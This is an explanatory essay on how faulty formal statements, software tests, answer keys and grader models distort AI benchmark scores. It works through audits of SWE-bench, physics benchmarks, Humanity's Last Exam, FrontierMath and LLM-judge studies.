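Mathematicians and AI developers now use machine-checked proofs to verify theorems. In the programming language Lean, people or language models write both the statement of a theorem and its proof, in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof that uses only the standard axioms, then, barring a bug in the kernel, the formal statement follows from those axioms. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks, and few other graders reject wrong outputs as dependably.

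The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind, so a proof can have the same problem as the factoring program. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 13. A faithful formal version is that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is prime. If someone leaves out "greater than n", the statement is true for every n because 3 and 5 are both prime, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. That proof is valid, but the twin prime conjecture is still open.

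Definitions can cause the same trouble less visibly. In Lean, 3 minus 5 is 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician would expect. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

Barwise remarked that errors often enter in the translation from an English description to a formal specification. Someone who understands both versions has to compare them, reading the definitions that the formal statement depends on. Lean's real benefit is that this comparison is usually far less work than checking the proof. If an evaluator gives the comparison to a language model instead, the check of the proof is still flawless, but the verdict on the informal theorem is only as reliable as that model.

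In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, Lean can check the steps, but readers still have to check whether the formal theorem is the same as the one stated in the manuscript.

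### Tests that reject correct programs

Very little everyday software has a formal specification, so evaluators grade AI-written code with tests, each of which specifies the correct result for one situation. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the developers' fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Tests in the second set passed both before and after, so they can detect damage to the rest of the program.

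Developers wrote these tests to check their own patches, which the benchmark uses as reference answers. They had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution. To remove tasks with unfair tests, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks in 2024, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark in February 2026, covering the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks. The summary describes all of these as tests that reject correct solutions, while the fuller account also counts faulty problem descriptions. Often the tests don't match the description. One task is to make a diagram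 tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which is not named in the description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require specific implementation details like this. In another 18.8%, they check for behaviour that the description omits. For example, one patch to a mathematics library fixed three problems, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one.

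The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because a capable model often failed them. Faulty tests are one reason a capable model fails, so this selection would tend to raise the rate. If none of the other 362 tasks had such flaws, the rate for all 500 would be 16.4%. Even that rate would matter, because the best systems were then scoring 80.9%, and the remaining 19.1% was only slightly larger than the share of faulty tasks.

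Some models passed faulty tasks anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software in question. Passing such a test is better evidence of what was in the training data than of programming skill.

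OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review with five engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these figures. It leaves out any faults that the filter missed, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks.

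By then the best model was passing 587 tasks (80.3%). Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken ones. Some of the tests may have been too lenient, and in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail.

OpenAI carried out both audits, and it has an interest in finding that failures are the benchmark's fault because it reports its own models' scores on these benchmarks. But the first audit found fault with a dataset that OpenAI had helped make, and the second with OpenAI's own advice. As a rough outside check, the LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* audited the whole set and estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. OpenAI also counted tests that are too lenient, which would account for some of the difference.

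### Tests that accept wrong programs

Researchers looking for lenient tests examined patches that had passed. Auditing the tasks that models fail is a poor way to find such tests, because lenient tests let incorrect patches pass.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran them on both the reference patches and the AI systems' patches. Two of the researchers examined each case where the patches behaved differently. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of its two inputs. The original test covered only missing data in both, so a patch that crashed when just one input had gaps had passed. In SWE-bench Verified, the team found 26 tasks with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong. They found more wrong patches by fixing the program that reads the test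 logs, which had misread test names in over half of the tasks. Together, these checks exposed 169 wrong patches in Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks. The scores changed little. The leading system's score fell from 55% to 53.6%, tying it with the second-place system.

A more aggressive search by some of the same researchers found much more. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write deliberately wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The 30 leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests in SWE-bench Verified. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, while the second system lost only 12 points and took the lead. A flawed grader still ranks systems correctly if its error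 rates are the same for all of them, but the original tests evidently didn't meet that condition.

Those counts also allow a rough estimate of the original tests' specificity, the share of wrong attempts they reject. Of the 15,000 attempts (30 systems on 500 tasks), 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, and so were the 2,184 that only the new tests rejected, the original tests rejected 3,959 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or 64%. If some of the 3,959 were correct, the figure is lower.

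It would be higher if the strengthened tests rejected correct patches, and there is reason to worry that they did. In one example from *SWE-ABS*, the task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference patch first converts the password to text. Another 25 patches don't, but they had passed because the original test used only a password that was already text. The new test also uses other kinds of password, and the paper's summary of the issue contains nothing about these. A careful programmer may well add the conversion, but OpenAI's reviewers faulted other tests for checking behaviour that the task description omits.

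*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the researchers inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation, found 53 in which the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. The count of 2,184 comes from the revised tests and still depends on the assumptions built into them about what a correct patch must do.

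People don't fully agree with such verdicts even when a counterexample backs them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models to identify wrong patches that had passed in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training, and kept only those confirmed by a counterexample. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of these patches without knowing the verdicts. One called 10 incorrect and the other 12. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some published counts of wrong patches are too high.

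The published rates also measure different things. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites one study in which 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks admit at least one incorrect patch that passes, and another in which 29.6% of accepted patches behave differently from the reference. The first figure counts tasks where a wrong patch could pass, which is little evidence of how often AI systems submit one. The second counts any difference in behavior, even a harmless one. Even so, these studies report too many wrong patches for mistaken verdicts to easily explain them all, and some examples are hard to dispute. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a partial fix to how Django makes special characters safe to display. The fix passes because the tests check the function it changes but never run a second function, which processes web addresses and needed a matching change.

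A correct test can also fail to measure the ability that evaluators want to know about. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that a task meant to show whether AI agents could write software to solve differential equations never required them to do so. The three strongest models did write real solvers, but the researchers concluded that a pass showed only that a program worked with the specified interface. The checking programs for the same set of tasks contained 28 defects, of which 24 caused them to reject correct work and 2 caused them to accept incorrect work.

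### When the reference and the checker share a mistake

All these studies rely to some degree on the reference patch. *UTBoost* treats it as the ground truth for resolving the issue, so although its authors reviewed disagreements by hand, they could not detect a mistake shared by the reference patch and an AI system's patch. The problem is clearest when the same program produces the reference answers and checks them.

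Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to particular cases. One of them, RuleArena Tax, asks how much tax a person owes. On line 22 of the form, the taxpayer subtracts one amount from another and enters zero if the result is zero or less. In one case, the subtraction gives −$1,090. The program that computes the reference answers carries this negative number forward instead of entering zero, and arrives at a refund of $387. A model that follows the form finds that the person owes $703, and the benchmark marks it wrong. Rerunning the program would reproduce the mistake. Xiao and Cai found it by comparing the program with the form.

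Restoring the zero changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. With the models' responses unchanged, the number of accepted answers rose from 241 to 261 for GPT6 Luna and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4. These corrections don't show that the rest of the calculation is right. One answer by a third model, Haiku 5.5, had matched the old reference only because other errors made up for the difference.

Mistakes can cancel within a reference program too. In a case from another benchmark, DeonticBench, a taxpayer, Alice, supports her father Bob, and the law grants 2,000 dollars for each of them. The reference program counts Bob twice and omits Alice. Its total of 4,000 dollars is correct, so the scorer accepts the answer, but anyone who used the program to train a model or decide other cases would carry over both errors.

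The largest effect came from a scorer whose reference answers were correct. The scorer for the tax task in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, deletes decimal points before it reads an amount, so it reads $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. After Xiao and Cai corrected this and a related fault with zero amounts, the number of accepted answers for each of the three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. Scorers can also accept wrong answers. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office tasks, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but the wrong conclusion about the budget, and the scorer gave them full marks.

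They chose the benchmarks and many of the cases because they could inspect the material, so their findings don't show how common such faults are. They used language models to help interpret the rules, and no legal or tax experts checked the readings. Checking the zero on line 22 and the decimal point hardly takes an expert, but some of their other findings depend on how a policy should be read, and for those they often don't settle which answer is right.

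A faulty reference can make models perform worse as well as look worse. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, gives models some of its own intermediate results as solved steps, and some of these understate how much property a debtor may protect. Xiao and Cai wrote a version of the task with explicit assumptions and tested three models on 69 cases. Haiku 5.5 answered 50 correctly with the original steps, 68 with corrected steps and all 69 with none. The other two models answered only three or four fewer cases correctly with the original steps than with none, and Gemma 4 did no better with the corrected steps than with the original ones.

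## Errors in reference answers

Wrong reference answers limit the score a model can get by answering correctly, just as faulty software tests do. If 10% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and the grader compares answers perfectly, a model that gets every question right scores 90%. Anyone who trusts the score will think the model got one question in ten wrong.

The same answer key, with 10% of its answers wrong, does much less harm when models are weak. If the wrong reference answers are spread randomly over the questions and a model's own mistakes never match them, the reported score is 0.9 times the true accuracy.

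| True accuracy | Reported score | Apparent errors | Share of apparent errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 28% | 29% |
| 90% | 81% | 19% | 47% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 10.9% | 91% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 100% |

A model whose true accuracy improves from 90% to 99% makes a tenth as many mistakes. If enough reference answers are wrong, though, its measured errors fall by less than half, and most of those that remain are mistakes in the answer key. These mistakes are probably concentrated in the hardest questions, which are also the hardest for question writers to check. Evaluators rely on those questions to tell the best models apart.

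### Re-grading six physics benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether low scores on physics benchmarks were due to the models' own mistakes. The Yale-led team had faculty members and graduate researchers check questions from six benchmarks. Three of these, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, consist largely of existing exercises and exam problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory), CritPt (research-level physics) and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test).

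The reviewers gave each case one of three labels. A *model error* is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference answer. A *grader error* is a correct answer that the grader rejected even though the reference answer was correct. A *benchmark error* is a defect in the question or the reference answer, such as a missing assumption. The table gives the number of cases with each label and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol before and after the corrections. Each score is averaged over four attempts per question, except the first CritPt score, which is averaged over five.

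| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions kept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 87 of 100 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 74 of 100 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 82 of 100 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 116 of 202 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 49 of 50 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
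| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 54 of 70 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On the three benchmarks from public sources, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 cases to the benchmark or the grader. Across all six benchmarks, they attributed 19 of 308 cases to the model.

Many of the grader errors are hard to dispute. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top, where each ball has weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference answer. PHYBench's grader gave the model zero because it measures how much editing would turn one expression into the other.

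Some reference answers are just as clearly wrong. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between stars asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the reference answer is −√2. Since a cosine is never more than 1, this ratio can't be negative. The algebra behind the answer is right, but the last line of arithmetic is wrong and should have given 2 − √2. In other cases the question has no single answer. A PRISM-Physics problem asks for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data. A CritPt question about the energy of a magnetic system doesn't say which of two common conventions it uses, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four.

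### Limits of the re-grading

On PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, the reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a preliminary run, and they dropped the ones they found faulty. Dropping a question that a model has failed can only raise its score, and on HLE-Physics this explains the entire rise. The model had 47.3% of its answers to 202 questions accepted before the audit (about 95) and 78.7% of 116 afterwards (about 91).

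Dropping faulty questions is reasonable, and Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved the problem correctly but its answer differed from a wrong reference answer. But questions that a model passes can be faulty too. The reviewers checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found 30 defective. GPT-5.6-Sol had an answer accepted on 36 of the 50, so it had passed at least 16 of the defective questions.

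Checking the passed questions might not have changed the HLE-Physics result much. In the preliminary run, which allowed up to five attempts, the model passed 104 questions and failed 98. Removing the 86 faulty questions and reversing the 4 grader errors gives it 108 right out of 116, or 93%. If the reviewers had also found a third of the 104 passed questions faulty and dropped them, the score would be about 73 out of 81, or 90%. Wrong answers that the grader accepted would matter more. If 10 of the 104 accepted answers were wrong, the score would be 98 out of 116, or 84%, and an audit of rejected answers could not have found any of them. OpenAI's check of SimpleQA could not have found such errors either.

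Reviewers used the label "benchmark error" whenever the question or reference was defective, whatever the model had answered, so the label doesn't mean that the model was right. One CMT-Benchmark question asks which of four statements about a quantum magnet are true. The reference answer was (a) and (c), and the model chose (a) and (b). An expert repaired the question by adding several missing assumptions and concluded that (a), (b) and (c) are all true. The model gave that answer to the repaired version.

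CritPt's official solutions aren't public, so the reviewers solved the problems themselves and graded GPT-5.6-Sol against their own answers. The earlier score of 32.3% came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks, and covered all 70 challenges. The reviewers had the expertise for 56 of them. With the original wording, the model scored 82.6% on those against the reviewers' answers. After they repaired 19 questions and dropped two, its score rose to 87.5%.

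So the repairs explain only about 5 of the 55 points. The choice of questions can't explain the rest, because a score of 32.3% on 70 questions equals about 22.6 correct answers, and even if all of these were among the 56, the original score on that subset would have been only about 40%. At least 42 points must therefore come from differences in how the two groups ran the model, in their reference answers or in their graders. Ansari and colleagues think graders like PHYBench's are mostly responsible. They may well be right, but checking would require the official solutions and the verdict on each question. Alternatively, some of the reviewers' solutions may contain the same mistakes as the model's. A single reviewer solved each problem and was allowed to use AI tools, though the instructions required independent verification of the results.

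In a separate audit, Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, and its own model Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%. This is some evidence that the Yale result doesn't depend on one group's solutions, although both audits may have made the same kind of mistake and Anthropic has an interest in high scores for its models.

The reviewers' labels were fairly reliable on the most important question, whether the model was at fault. On the four benchmarks where they examined failures, two people reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56, or 29%. In 34 of those disagreements, one blamed the question or reference and the other blamed the grader. In the other 22, or 11% of the 196 cases, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. This agreement is weaker evidence than usual because all the reviewers had seen a preliminary review written by an AI.

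### Correcting a benchmark from end to end

Checking every question avoids the bias of checking only failures. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam with the help of outside experts, their own reviewers and several language models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because they lacked the expertise or sources to settle them.

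The revised group includes questions where only the worked solution was defective, which doesn't affect scores, so these figures don't mean that nearly half the reference answers were wrong. On the questions with a changed problem or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and the other models gained between 30 and 40 points. On the whole benchmark, the seven models in the results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points.

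Some of the revisions depend on how a question is interpreted. In one technique, a "draft" model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. One question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because computer chips produce slightly different numbers when the model proposes text than when it checks it. The reviewers changed the answer to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test on real hardware might still prefer the original.

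Zhai and colleagues also used language models to help pick out suspect questions. They ran several models eight times on each question and treated extreme disagreement with the reference answer as a warning sign. This method is sensible, but it finds mistakes that lower the models' scores more easily than mistakes that raise them. Most of the team work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than most of the others, so there is no sign that the revisions favoured it.

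Unpublished and carefully vetted questions can have high error rates too. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It then had people review them, and released a corrected version in June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The rate was about 43% in the main set and 38% in the most difficult tier, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the errors.

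If all of those faults had made the reference answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored about 58% on the original version. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose after the correction, and Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier. Only twelve of the problems are public, so outsiders cannot check most of the corrections. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of it.

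### Finding suspect labels from the pattern of answers

Expert review is expensive, and a benchmark with 20,000 items may never get it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) look for wrong reference answers by examining which models agree with them. Better models should match a correct reference answer more often than worse models do, so a reference answer that better models match less often may be wrong.

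Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, makes this idea precise. In the version that they use, the probability that a model matches the reference answer is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability is close to c for very weak models, which may match the key by guessing, and close to d for very strong ones.

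The method first estimates every model's ability from items on which better models generally do better. It then holds those abilities fixed and fits the curve to each item twice. The first fit sets d to 1, so the probability of matching the key rises towards 1 as ability increases. The second sets d to 0, so the probability falls towards 0. If the falling curve fits the answers better, the method flags the item.

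Land and Bikel applied this method to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice tests, and the other four test whether a model can pick the best of several responses to a prompt, with the benchmark's makers' choice stored as the label. After they removed items on which all the ordinary models gave the same answer, and a few with ties or invalid answers, 19,164 items remained, of which the method flagged 874. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (with no single best answer), compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 items with the strongest signal, leaving out subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled.

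These percentages depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, another language model, because reviewing some 20,000 items by hand was impractical. GPT-5.4 read models' arguments for and against each label and decided whether it was right. It may share mistakes with the strong models whose disagreement triggered the flags. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking of suspect items, but that doesn't rule out a mistake common to many models. The researchers reviewed the items with the strongest signals themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes upheld labels they would have called subjective.

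Errors often spread from one benchmark to the next. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is to work out how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer key gives 150, but the correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version that others made from GSM8K. Another problem, about how far a hawk's falling prey travels, had the right answer in its original source, 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 when the problem was converted to multiple choice for a later benchmark, MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench, which tests grader models, has a copy of that key, and both of the responses that graders must choose between for this problem are wrong.

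Mechanical rules for creating labels cause other errors. In one item from the RM-Bench benchmark, the user asks for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The response labelled better restates the request in one sentence, while the one labelled worse contains a working program. RM-Bench pairs short responses with long ones to test whether graders favour style over substance, but the short response in this item doesn't include a program.

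A flag is a reason to review an item, not proof that its key is wrong, since strong models can converge on a tempting wrong answer while weak ones guess. The method flagged 6 of 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, an expert-written science test whose wrong options are meant to tempt non-specialists. Land and Bikel treated all six as correctly labelled, although no specialist re-checked them. The method also misses many faults, and it cannot detect a wrong key if strong models have learned to give the same wrong answer. If the 3% rate holds for all 18,290 unflagged items, about 550 of them are mislabelled or subjective, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones.

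A model's agreement with known errors in an answer key can also be a sign that it was trained on or tuned to the benchmark. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, a model that scores responses and that developers use to train other models. On flagged items in the benchmarks that compare responses, it agreed with the suspect label 78% of the time, while comparable models agreed 38% of the time. This suggests that it had encountered the labels or similar data in training, or that its developers had tuned it to these benchmarks. The SWE-bench tasks that a model passed by using details missing from the description raise the same suspicion. Neither case is proof, and the reward model may just have learned the same crude rules that produced the labels.

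### Mistakes in the audits

An audit's own software, graders and judgements can be wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented such errors in their own audit, which made small changes to the items of five safety benchmarks to see whether two models' scores changed when they should and not otherwise. This differs from checking an answer key, and they don't claim that their findings generalise, but several of the faults they found could occur in any re-grading.

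One program was supposed to test whether relabelling the answer options affected scores on two of the benchmarks, but the scoring code never received the new labels, so the models answered the same questions as before. An unchanged score would have looked like evidence of robustness. Another program failed to recognise the answer in 56% of one model's responses and counted them as wrong.

CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences to test whether a model prefers the more stereotypical one. One model chose the stereotypical sentence almost every time. The software had stored that sentence as the "correct" answer, so the model scored 99%, which would look like excellent fairness if read as accuracy.

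They introduced one of the bugs while fixing another. For ToxiGen, a benchmark on recognising toxic statements, their new code looked for the two possible labels among the 50 most probable continuations of the text. Often neither label was there, so the code gave both a probability of zero and defaulted to the more common answer. As a result, changes in wording had no measured effect. They discovered the bug only when they inspected the probabilities.

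Li and colleagues therefore ask auditors to publish a history of the faults they found, including how each one affected the results and whether it arose during a repair. Such a history would help with answer keys too. *HLE-Verified*, for instance, gives DeepSeek-V3.2's gain on the full benchmark as 11.50 points in its table and 10.79 in its text. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion, but a reader can't tell which version of the data or code produced each number.

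### When corrections change rankings

If wrong reference answers penalise every model in proportion to its accuracy, correcting them raises all the scores without changing the ranking. This is roughly what happened on the full Humanity's Last Exam, where the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results table kept their order. Epoch AI also reports similar rankings on the corrected FrontierMath. On CritPt, the six models that Ansari and colleagues evaluated kept their order too, but the gaps between them changed a great deal. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 15 points to 33.

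A fault can change the ranking of models when it affects some more than others. Before the re-grading of PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5%, well behind Fable 5 at 39.5% and Gemini at 46.5%. Afterwards it was first, with 90.2% to Gemini's 89.9% and Fable's 87.6%. Most of its rejections had been grader errors, so it probably wrote correct answers in forms the editing-distance grader rejected, and did so more often than the other two models. Its original 20-point deficit to Gemini therefore had little to do with its ability in physics. Its new lead over Gemini means little, because it comes from a single accepted attempt out of 348.

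The choice of which questions to audit can also change how models rank. On UGPhysics, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from second place to first after the reviewers dropped faulty questions that it had failed. Nobody examined the questions that only Gemini or Fable had failed, so faulty questions may still be lowering those models' scores. Reviewers who want to compare models should choose questions without regard to any one model's failures, or give each model's failures equal attention.

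Model rankings are more likely to change on small groups of questions. GPT-5.2 rose from third to first on the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, but it stayed third on the full benchmark, where these questions are a minority.

When correcting a key reverses the ranking of two models, the reversal is most useful if it shows that one of them had learned the key's mistakes. In the earlier example of a key with 30 false answers, correcting them would put the model that knew all the facts ahead of the one that had learned from the author's faulty pages.

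## When a grader model can recognise a correct answer

A grader model with the answer key has to check only whether an output gives the same answer as the key, while one without the key has to check whether the output is true. A model can detect that "103 kilometres" doesn't match "105 km" without any information about cycling in South Africa. But to check without the key whether the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour was 103 kilometres long, it needs the length of the course or information from which to work it out. Good results at matching are therefore weak evidence that a grader can judge truth without a key.

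### When checking is easier than solving

Someone who can't solve a problem can sometimes still check a solution. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but multiplying 89 by 97 is easy. Lean's kernel can check a proof it could never have found. In both cases, the output contains what the grader needs to check it.

A grader cannot tell from a bare fact such as "105 km" whether it is right. If a model gives the result of a long calculation without the steps, the grader has to redo the calculation. Factors are easy to check when the model supplies them, but if it replies that 8,629 has no factors other than 1 and itself, the grader has to rule out every candidate.

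The errors a grader makes when it lacks the relevant knowledge can depend on how it works. If it compares the output with its own answer and that answer is wrong, it rejects correct outputs as well as most wrong ones, except those that contain the same mistake. This mainly lowers its sensitivity. A grader that instead checks the output for mistakes will accept plausible ones that it lacks the knowledge to detect, which lowers its specificity.

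### Questions the grader cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a grader's own knowledge matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark with reference answers written by GPT-4. They rewrote 15 of those 40 answers because they were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning.

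Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses, marking a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the human graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the remaining responses, first with no reference answer, then with their own answer as the reference, and finally with the human-written one.

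In one version of the test, the grader saw a correct and an incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. The table shows how well four of the graders agreed with the people, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Grader | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
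| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.83 once it had a good reference. Its earlier low agreement was therefore mostly due to not knowing the right answer, rather than to hard questions producing responses that are inherently hard to compare.

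The reference could also matter more than the grader's strength. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 68%. Yet Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen with a human-written reference could grade the same set of responses better than GPT-4o without one.

A model can write the reference, as long as a person checks it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the graders' overall kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed, and 0.46 with no reference. The researchers also edited references so that they looked much the same but reached a wrong answer. Kappa fell to 0.21 with these, lower than the 0.50 that the graders reached with a reference taken from some other question.

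The people who graded the responses saw the same human-written references as the grader model, so a wrong reference could lead both to the same mistake, which would count as agreement. The study is therefore good evidence that a reference helps a model reproduce expert grading, but weaker evidence that the grading is right. The models in the study are also old. Newer ones can answer many more questions, but this gives them only a limited advantage as graders, because evaluators keep writing harder questions to tell the newest models apart, and those models are also used as graders.

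### Generous verdicts without a reference

Without a reference answer, grader models seem to err mostly by accepting answers they can't fault. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied this in two stages and three languages. They first tested how much the grader models knew about the grading task, then varied whether the prompt included the reference answer and where it appeared. Without the reference answer, the graders tended to accept wrong answers. Adding it reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings.

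That figure is the extreme, not the typical case, and a reversed verdict isn't necessarily a better one. But people graded a subset of the answers, and the changes generally brought the graders closer to them. Kranti and Vajjala recommend that anyone who plans to use a grader without references should first try it on a sample that has them. (The section on trusted samples explains how to correct a score with such a sample.)

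*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports the same asymmetry in other models. They were good at recognising correct outputs, but all were poor at recognising wrong ones (low specificity). A grader like this inflates the scores of weak models most, as in the earlier worked example.

The problem remains when a grader is asked for a rating instead of a verdict. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 grader models rated responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings changed from one run to the next and bunched near the top of the scale. The researchers attribute this to most responses looking good when a grader sees each one on its own.

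Numerical answers may be especially hard to judge by reading, since a solar cell efficiency of 21.3% looks as plausible as one of 23.1%. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) covers 4,530 answers by six systems to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells with computable answers. Only 20.4% of the systems' answers were correct. Without the answer key, two fairly small open-weight graders failed to tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. Even with the key, one grader's verdicts implied an accuracy of 32.5% rather than 20.4%, so matching answers to a key isn't always easy.

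### What a reference answer can settle

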